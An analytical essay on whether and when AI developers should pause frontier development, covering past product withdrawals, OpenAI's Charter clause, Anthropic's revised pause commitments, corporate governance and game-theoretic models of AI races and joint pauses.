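People in the forum discussion couldn't find a company that had closed because its product was too dangerous. They wondered about tobacco companies, but the nearest example anyone offered was Patagonia, a clothing company that gave most of its shares to a nonprofit that funds climate work in 2022 and kept selling clothes. However, companies have given up particular AI products, and we can see who took over.

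In June 2020 IBM told Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM was a minor supplier, and police forces kept buying from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. IBM wanted a national debate on whether police should use the technology, but Congress passed no general law. IBM also didn't leave the field completely. In 2023 it took a contract for a British government system that includes face matching, and said this kept its promise because the system wasn't for mass surveillance.

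Two days after IBM's announcement, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year, hoping Congress would pass rules in that time. Congress didn't, and Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. The same specialists could serve the few police forces known to have used Rekognition. Boston and Portland, Oregon, restricted facial recognition later in 2020, but the companies' decisions can't have started the trend, because San Francisco had restricted it in 2019.

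Microsoft made a similar promise the day after Amazon. All three companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and the public pressure they shared could explain their decisions even if no company's restraint had influenced the others.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let its contract lapse the following year. Other contractors continued the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most prominent of them and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project.

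Some rules followed, but they were voluntary or internal. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, perhaps encouraged by the dispute over Maven. Neither step stopped the department from expanding Maven.

Frontier AI resembles Maven more than facial recognition, because governments regard it as a matter of national security and will probably look for another supplier if one withdraws. But far fewer companies can develop frontier AI than could match faces or label drone footage, so these cases probably exaggerate how easily others could replace a frontier developer. In another respect they understate how much of the work others would take over, because IBM, Amazon and Google kept most of their engineers and computers, while a developer that closed would make its own available to others.

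### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would then leave the race, and its people and chips would go to a developer chosen partly for its caution. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

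Closing OpenAI and moving its researchers and chips to another project could reduce the danger even if that project became faster. The combined project would have one fewer competitor close behind, so it could spend more time on safety without losing its lead. But if it used the added researchers and chips only to go faster, AGI would arrive sooner. The combined project would also have a great deal of power, and nobody could be sure it would remain careful.

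OpenAI came close to something similar in the week of Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger would probably have put Amodei in charge, but talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called practical obstacles, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever named Toner as the director who had suggested the idea, and she publicly disputed his account. The board was looking for a way out of a crisis rather than invoking the Charter's clause, but the episode suggests that investors' agreements could make the clause harder to use.

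It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles and doesn't mention stepping aside. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but the omission doesn't prove that. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June.

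OpenAI also made promises about the Charter to two states when it restructured. Its agreement with California requires the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware's attorney general set a condition that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the clause and to explain what it has done to prepare for using it.

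In November OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. The commitment might require OpenAI to stop its own work, but not to help anyone else.

The clause in OpenAI's Charter would be hard to use even if OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was both closer to AGI and careful enough to deserve its help, and the Charter names no outside judge. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had almost equal public scores this spring, so each company could reasonably say that the other wasn't about to reach AGI first.

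## How does protecting the public differ from protecting the company?

When an AI company halts work in the name of safety, it may be protecting the public from a catastrophe or its own money, market position and reputation. Many halts do some of both, but one that helps the company may not benefit anyone else.

| | The public is safer | The public is no safer |
|---|---|---|
| The company gains | Anthropic protects its model weights from theft | IBM gives up facial recognition, and police buy from other suppliers |
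| The company loses | A developer with a 90-day lead stops all work for six weeks | A trailing developer stops, and the leaders carry on |

Securing model weights protects both the public and the company, because criminals could misuse a stolen model and competitors could profit from it. IBM's withdrawal cost it little and kept it out of a bitter political argument. A company that fears liability might also withdraw a hacking tool on its lawyers' advice. If its customers then move to a rival with weaker safeguards, nobody can sue the company over the next attack, but the withdrawal hasn't prevented it.

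The leading developer gives up nearly half its lead when it stops for six weeks to gain time for the public, while a trailing developer that stops loses customers without benefiting the public. A company's losses from a halt therefore don't prove that the halt helped anyone.

### How survival becomes the aim

A company's interests can crowd out the public's even if nobody lies. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels described something similar happening to Germany's Social Democrats. They wanted to overturn the existing order, and for that they needed members, dues, newspapers and paid officials. The officials then avoided anything that might provoke the government into dissolving the party. Michels concluded that the organisation had turned from a means into an end. In August 1914, partly because it feared suppression, the party voted to fund a war it had opposed until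 days before.

In 1940 another sociologist, Robert Merton, described the displacement of goals, in which officials learn to follow a rule so thoroughly that they keep following it when it defeats its purpose. An organisation's effort to survive isn't always bad for the public, though. David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) studied the American charity now called the March of Dimes, which had set out to defeat polio. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and three years later the charity began working on birth defects instead of closing.

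A frontier developer has far more to protect than a party or a charity. It needs investors to fund billions of dollars' worth of chips, and its staff own shares. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion. Its managers can see revenue, benchmark scores and the share price at any time, but nobody can measure how much risk the company removed last quarter. This makes it easier to argue for protecting the company when that conflicts with protecting the public.

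### Does the mission require a place at the frontier?

Amodei argues for staying near the front because a careful company there can raise everyone's standards. This argument holds if being near the front achieves things that trailing wouldn't, and if those gains outweigh the harm of speeding up the race. If he is right, rivals will adopt the company's safeguards sooner than they otherwise would, and some important safety research will require the newest models. If rivals copied only the easy practices, or researchers got the same results with year-old models, the company should be willing to fall back.

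The argument that a careful company should keep developing AI can't be tested if every outcome counts in its favor. The company can cite reckless rivals or an accident as evidence that it is needed, and careful rivals or a year without accidents as evidence that it is helping. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", citing the revenue and parts of its commercial lead that it had given up. Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but they don't show that the strategy has achieved its aim of making others more careful.

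OpenAI's leaders have used an argument with a similar weakness. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation" of superintelligence, as quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. A company that thinks superintelligence is coming anyway has a reason to continue development regardless of what it learns about its own models. But they also suggested in the post that the leading projects could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, so they evidently thought people could control the pace of development, even if stopping it would be difficult.

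Anthropic has acknowledged evidence against part of its strategy. In February 2026, it reviewed what its responsible scaling policy had achieved (Anthropic, 2026). It credited the policy with better filters against biological weapons and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly hadn't happened. Anthropic responded by changing its promise to pause and staying at the frontier. Goal displacement would lead to that choice, but so would an honest conclusion that pausing alone does no good.

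### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safeguards. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability from more computing power or better algorithms. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs. For example, a model belonged at level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to stop training before a model became too capable for its safeguards.

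Anthropic also anticipated the excuse that rivals would build dangerous models anyway. Wanting to avoid a race to the bottom, it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

After more than two years of revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had loosened some details. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model.

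On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

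Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation developers most often give as their reason for not stopping.

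Anthropic may already be near the capability threshold. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. METR's main estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic this autumn was 1.9 times, and METR tentatively attributed most of it to AI. The policy's definition is stricter, because progress must also be twice as fast as in the best sustained period without much help from AI. Even if Anthropic crossed the threshold, it has promised to delay only if it is well ahead or its competitors are all careful.

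Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it struggled to persuade others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND described protection against hackers working for the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

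Other explanations were blunter. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind, and a promise to pause is useful because a developer may change its mind too.

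Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

The new reasoning is better than the old in one respect, because if pausing alone would raise the total risk, a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do would harm the public. But Anthropic now has to estimate how far behind its rivals are and how careful they are, which the old rule didn't require. It has little information about either and a financial incentive to misjudge both.

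Although Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it postponed a training run in November. But outsiders can no longer easily point to a rule and show that Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

### What would trigger the newer promises?

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote in November that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It is hard to imagine what evidence would change his mind, because a determined optimist can always treat a dangerous model as one failed attempt and expect the next to succeed.

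OpenAI has promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and it has paired that promise with a rough procedure. Before a developer moves to a higher tier of capability, it must show that it has protected itself against the risks of that tier, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. The Tribune reported that Altman also told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train a system unless they can make a strong case that it would stay under human control.

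Altman's version is stronger than Amodei's because Anthropic would continue until it became convinced that nobody can build AI safely, while OpenAI would have to stop unless it could show that people would stay in control. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met that condition, and Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's November statement has no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI wants to track capability by perplexity, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

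| Promise | What would trigger a halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | A model too capable for its safeguards | Anthropic, using published levels |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Inadequate safeguards on a highly capable model, if Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors are all careful | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with its board and trustees |
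| Amodei, November 2026 | A belief that nobody can build AI safely | Presumably Anthropic's leaders |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | The prospect of superintelligence that people can't control | OpenAI |

In September Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 footnote but hard to reconcile with its 2026 policy. He added that OpenAI now writes safety cases, explicit arguments that a system is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs it expects to meaningfully raise capabilities. An outside reviewer with access to those documents could check whether OpenAI ever cancels a run because the argument isn't good enough.

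### The legal room to stop

Neither company could truthfully claim that the law forbids it to stop. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Courts generally accept the directors' decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose something a person of sound judgement could approve. A commenter in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive, openly expect shareholders to lose a great deal of money, and still win in court.

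But the public can't sue to make the directors stop. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. At a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, but at a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's recent market value, 2% would be about $26 billion. Its listing in November therefore opened these lawsuits to many more investors. One of them could sue because Anthropic had neglected the public, but most would probably care more about the share price.

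Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to counter such pressure. Under the terms it announced in 2023, trustees who own no shares in the company choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change those terms without the trustees' consent.

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether development continues and then inform the board and the Trust. But if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve. A check makes sense here because this is where the company is most likely to fool itself. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so presumably decides which cases need the board's and the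 Trust's approval.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured two more protections. The company's directors may consider only its mission when deciding safety and security matters, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can order measures up to halting a model's release. On paper, this gives OpenAI's directors a clearer duty to put safety first than Anthropic's have. But the foundation's and company's boards had nearly the same members at the time of the restructuring, and it is less clear that the committee could stop a training run.

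### Do calls to slow down serve the leaders?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. The law Amodei wants would require government testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford these requirements more easily than a newcomer.

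Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Whether it does depends on how the law defines a frontier model. Hot Air, an opinion site hostile to his proposals, relays the complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation set the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. That is about 1% of what today's leading models take, and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A new company could reach that threshold long before it threatened the leading companies.

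A draft bill that leaked in October was also much gentler on the leaders than Amodei's essays. According to Tech Trenches, the government could have halted a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state AI rules. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part.

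According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that real influence over regulation works slowly, over years and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public. That is a fair defence of Amodei's essays, but not of a bill that Anthropic was promoting privately.

Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that every warning this year came close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic released so many models in 2026, while preparing to list its shares, that almost any warning would have come close to one of these events.

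A rule that benefits Anthropic may still protect the public. It helps to ask how much the rule would burden the company that wants it. A long waiting period would hurt Anthropic a lot, since its business plan relies on using its models to build better ones. A low computing threshold would mostly burden companies that are further behind.

### Signs that a company means it

Outsiders can check whether a company committed itself before it knew what it would have to give up, even though they can't read its executives' motives. Anthropic has shown it can set a precise goal. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an in-house method for defeating its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything outside participants had found in its bug bounties, which pay people for discovering flaws. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October,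 according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But it judged the result itself, and missing the goal wouldn't have stopped any training. With the November delay, a training run does depend on the result, but Anthropic alone judges whether its security and alignment are good enough. A published test that Anthropic had to pass before pretraining could begin would be much more convincing.

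A sincere company should also be willing to give up something it values, as Anthropic gave up model-building work when it moved staff to safety work. A rise in the share price doesn't prove that the company gave up nothing by halting, because investors may think the halt makes a disaster less likely. But the company should be able to name what it lost, such as a customer, a contract or several months of its lead, and let an outsider confirm the loss.

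The outsider has to be independent. Hot Air complains that the available evaluators come from the same movement as Anthropic and share its funders. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports deal with part of this. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in the company, and those people may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The rules don't exclude people who share Anthropic's outlook. A reviewer whom Anthropic's critics had helped to choose would be harder to dismiss.

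The hardest condition to meet is that whoever makes the decision has nothing to gain from continuing. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his proposed law would let a government agency block training. The closest Anthropic has to such a decision-maker now is its trustees, who own no shares. But they rely on the company for information, and they may be unable to enforce a decision that the staff oppose. OpenAI's outside directors held no shares in 2023 either, and they gave in within days once nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees now own shares in a company worth many times what OpenAI was worth then.

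## What do models of the race say about pausing alone and together?

A developer deciding whether to pause has to guess what its rivals will do, and they have to guess what it will do. The simplest way game theorists study such decisions is with a table of payoffs, the values that each player puts on each outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses one to show how the situation looks to someone who wants their country to race for AGI. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

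| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

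Joint restraint is stable only if each player prefers it to racing alone. In this model the players don't, because each values racing alone at 4 and joint restraint at 3. Stopping alone makes sense only for a player that would rather fall behind than race side by side, and no player in this model would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. For example, it would leave less time for safety research on each generation of models and could undermine nuclear deterrence. So they cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for everyone without changing anyone's choice, because 1 is still better than 0.

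Lowering the payoff of 4 for racing alone would do more. Suppose it fell to 2, because a country might lose control of its own AI even with no competitor close behind. Each country would then hold back as long as the other did. But a mutual race would also be stable, since neither country would want to be the only one to stop. If the payoff of a mutual race also fell below 0, each would hold back whatever the other did.

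Formal models of the AI race differ mostly on whether only racing is stable, only restraint is stable, or both are, and on why.

### A race to the bottom

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that developers in the 2016 model differ in capability and each choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a developer down, so taking fewer improves its chance of winning but makes a catastrophe more likely if it wins. The model also varies how much a developer loses when a rival wins.

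The main result is a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes developers to skimp on safety. The race gets worse if developers know more about each other's progress. A developer that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping one round of tests would put it in front, while one that doesn't know who is ahead can't be as sure that this would help. More competitors also tend to make restraint harder.

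Each developer in this model chooses its level of safety only once. It can't slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again, so we can't learn much about pausing from the model.

### Racing to a chosen distance, then waiting

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. Their model has two companies, which can change speed at any moment.

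In this model, a safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before it becomes dangerous. The threshold rises at a fixed rate as alignment research and institutions improve, but more slowly than the companies can advance at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a risk of disaster at every moment, and that risk grows the further it goes. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

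Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing at top speed raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so each company gains 10% a year when both do it. Suppose also that safety advances at half of top speed, and that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both companies slow to the speed of safety, each gains 5% a year, which is 5 percentage points less. If only one slows down, it gives up 10 points, because its rival still takes just as much business from it.

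| Risk of disaster above the threshold | General condition | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | λ < (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | λ > (1 − g)a | Pacing |

Here *g* is the speed of safety work as a share of top speed, *a* is the growth in profit from a company's own progress at top speed, and *b* is the damage from its rival's progress. λ is the yearly risk or, if the risk rises with distance, the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth the same. Faster safety work, a more dangerous technology and more patient companies all make pacing easier.

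Under pacing, a company's strategy depends on whether it is behind, ahead of or level with its rival. A company that is behind develops at top speed until it catches up. The leader works out how far above the threshold it is worth going, races to that point, and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The best distance may be zero, in which case the leader pauses at once. Once the companies are level, if they are only a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up and then develop only as fast as safety improves.

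Whenever the risk is at or above the lower limit in the table, neither company can gain by abandoning its strategy, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. But the strategy doesn't always lead to safety. If the leader is already far above the threshold, its best plan is to race forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the risk continued. Companies in this model can therefore miss their chance to pace, so the result offers little reassurance if AI is already far ahead of safety research.

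In the middle range, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader at the threshold slows to the speed of safety while its rival catches up. If the rival also slows down months later, the leader earns more than it would have by racing immediately. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The loss is only 1.5%, but a company that cares solely about profit would still refuse to slow down.

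A threat can also keep both companies pacing in this range. Each company promises to pace for as long as the other does, and to race forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is an equilibrium, so once both companies are racing, neither would gain by pacing alone.

The threat works less well if companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each company sees what its rival has built, so a company that cheats can build an advantage in secret. The longest delay at which pacing remains stable depends heavily on the risk. With the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, it is about eight years if the risk is 8% a year, but less than two and a half months if the risk is 5.1%. Leading developers often keep models in-house for longer than two and a half months. If the risk is above the upper limit, pacing is stable whatever the delay.

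Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by letting embedded evaluators reveal unreleased progress. In their model, developers can use what they learn about each other to catch and punish a cheat. The older *Racing to the Precipice* finds that developers skimp more on safety when they know more about each other, but in that model they can use the knowledge only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. Real developers can use it both ways, so greater openness probably helps most once they have an agreement to enforce.

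### How long can a country stop alone?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks similar questions about two countries, one six months behind the other. He finds that the leader can stop for at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

This is because a follower advances both by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. Suppose the gap is 30 units of capability, and the follower gains 5 units a month, 4 of them by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed, because its gains from learning shrink along with the gap. Halfway there, it gains only 2 units a month from the leader, and near the end almost none.

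The six and the 12 months are both inputs to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated that for both to be true, the follower must initially get 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the follower learned nothing from the leader and kept up through its own research, it would catch up in six months. If it learned half as fast as Gan assumes, but did no more research of its own to compensate, the leader could stop for about 15 months.

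This matters for the simple delay formula because benchmark scores show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which can be much shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. A rival that trails by six months on benchmarks and depends on the leader for ideas may need a year to catch up if the leader stops.

Gan also estimates the probability of a catastrophe between two milestones, AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At top speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. The estimate depends on whether the danger ends as soon as one country reaches the second milestone, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone, or lasts until both have reached it.

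| What the countries do | Catastrophe, if the danger ends when one finishes | Catastrophe, if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader stops for 12 months and does no safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Both stop for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

On the more hopeful assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader alone works almost as well as a joint one. If both countries stopped for 12 months, the probability would be 27%, only two points lower than if the leader stopped alone. When the leader stops alone, the follower spends those 12 months reaching the level at which the leader stopped, and in Gan's model its AI isn't dangerous before then. But a joint pause can last longer, and after 36 months the probability would be down to 2.3%.

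On the other assumption, a lone pause barely helps, because the follower carries on to the second milestone with its weaker safety programme. Nobody knows whether the first country to build such powerful AI could or would protect the others, so choosing between the two columns is mostly a guess. In the left-hand column, a pause achieves little without safety research during it.

All these probabilities depend on earlier guesses. Gan assumes that development at top speed carries a 75% risk, even without a foreign rival. He also sets the value of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's opinion that strict safety rules would lower that risk to 40%. On his numbers, a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the danger of every later model by almost two-thirds. The table is useful for comparing policies, but it isn't evidence that the risk is close to 80%.

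Gan tests a rule that is relevant to the waiting periods Amodei favours. It makes a country's researchers use models from some months earlier. In Gan's model, the rule lowers the risk from that country's own AI from 75% to 68%, but with a foreign rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows development most near the end, so it gives the rival time to catch up when AI is most dangerous. A waiting period might still be a good idea, but in this model it needs to apply abroad as well.

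### The agreement that runs out of time

In a joint pause, neither country gains on the other as long as both comply, but there is a danger that one will cheat by continuing its research in secret. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though nobody is allowed to use it to build better AI. In the model, research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power makes a country's own research only twice as fast. After 24 months, computing power has grown 16-fold, so a secret research programme would run four times as fast as at the start of the pause.

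A country that began to cheat on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it first complied for 12 months, it would need 8.6 months, and after 24 months of compliance, about 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but the longer the country waits before cheating, the less time the other country has to notice and respond.

Gan then asks how long the countries would keep paying for inspections. In his example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors discover it in time, because the other country then restarts and both are racing. Cheating is therefore worth no more than keeping the agreement if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more.

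With Gan's assumed costs, the agreement stops being worth it after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it can last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If the countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors can verify this, it lasts 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040 would need better terms than any of these. A 32% chance of discovery should deter a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

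Agreements are harder between closely matched rivals. If a follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and can keep up without learning from it, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Under Gan's cost assumptions, no agreement could begin. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best public models are about equally capable, would have less time to respond to each other than the United States would have to respond to China. But inspectors can probably get into two American companies more easily than into Chinese data centres.

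The agreement also depends on the threat to restart. The example above uses lower risks than Gan's catastrophe table. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in that table, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If development at top speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement collapses almost at once. An agreement of this kind works best when a race would be very dangerous, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to join it.

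Gan's definition of a successful cheat is open to question. He counts a country as beaten once its rival passes the level at which that country paused. But in his own simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while its rival cheats from the start still reaches the second milestone first, because its research is much faster once it resumes. Being overtaken is a disaster only if the rival can use its temporary lead to do something decisive.

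### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a severe catastrophe will not necessarily make everyone stop racing, because the loser of the race suffers the catastrophe too.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 8. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case the side that deploys first gains 20 and the other side gains nothing. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. The side that deploys first can expect to gain 16, lose 20 from the catastrophe and spend 8 on deployment, for a net loss of 12. The side that waits can expect to lose 20 from the catastrophe. So each side would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy.

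If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the side that deploys expects to lose 192 and the side that waits expects to lose 200. Going first is still better by 8, because the loss from the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. When that loss is 100, each side wants to go first once the prize is worth more than 10, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range, which extends from 10 to 260 when the loss is 1,000.

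A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to go first. Dearnaley gives a careful developer an 80% chance of success and a rival 60%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the careful developer would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from doing so. Anthropic makes a similar argument for staying at the frontier.

Tan's argument leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. If waiting together is worth 0, each side would rather wait than deploy at an expected loss of 12, as long as it trusts the other to wait too. Adding that outcome makes both racing and restraint stable in his example. Tan excludes it on purpose, because his model describes a race already under way, in which a rival will deploy if you don't. He says the choice before a race begins is described by a RAND study, in which cooperation becomes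 stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

This makes Tan's result a strong argument against stopping alone. If a rival is certain to deploy equally dangerous AI, stopping changes only who gets the prize. The result is a weaker argument against stopping together, because Tan assumes the two sides lack the trust that an agreement is supposed to create. He doubts that voluntary pauses would work and prefers to change the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would keep either side from deploying before it was worthwhile for the two sides combined.

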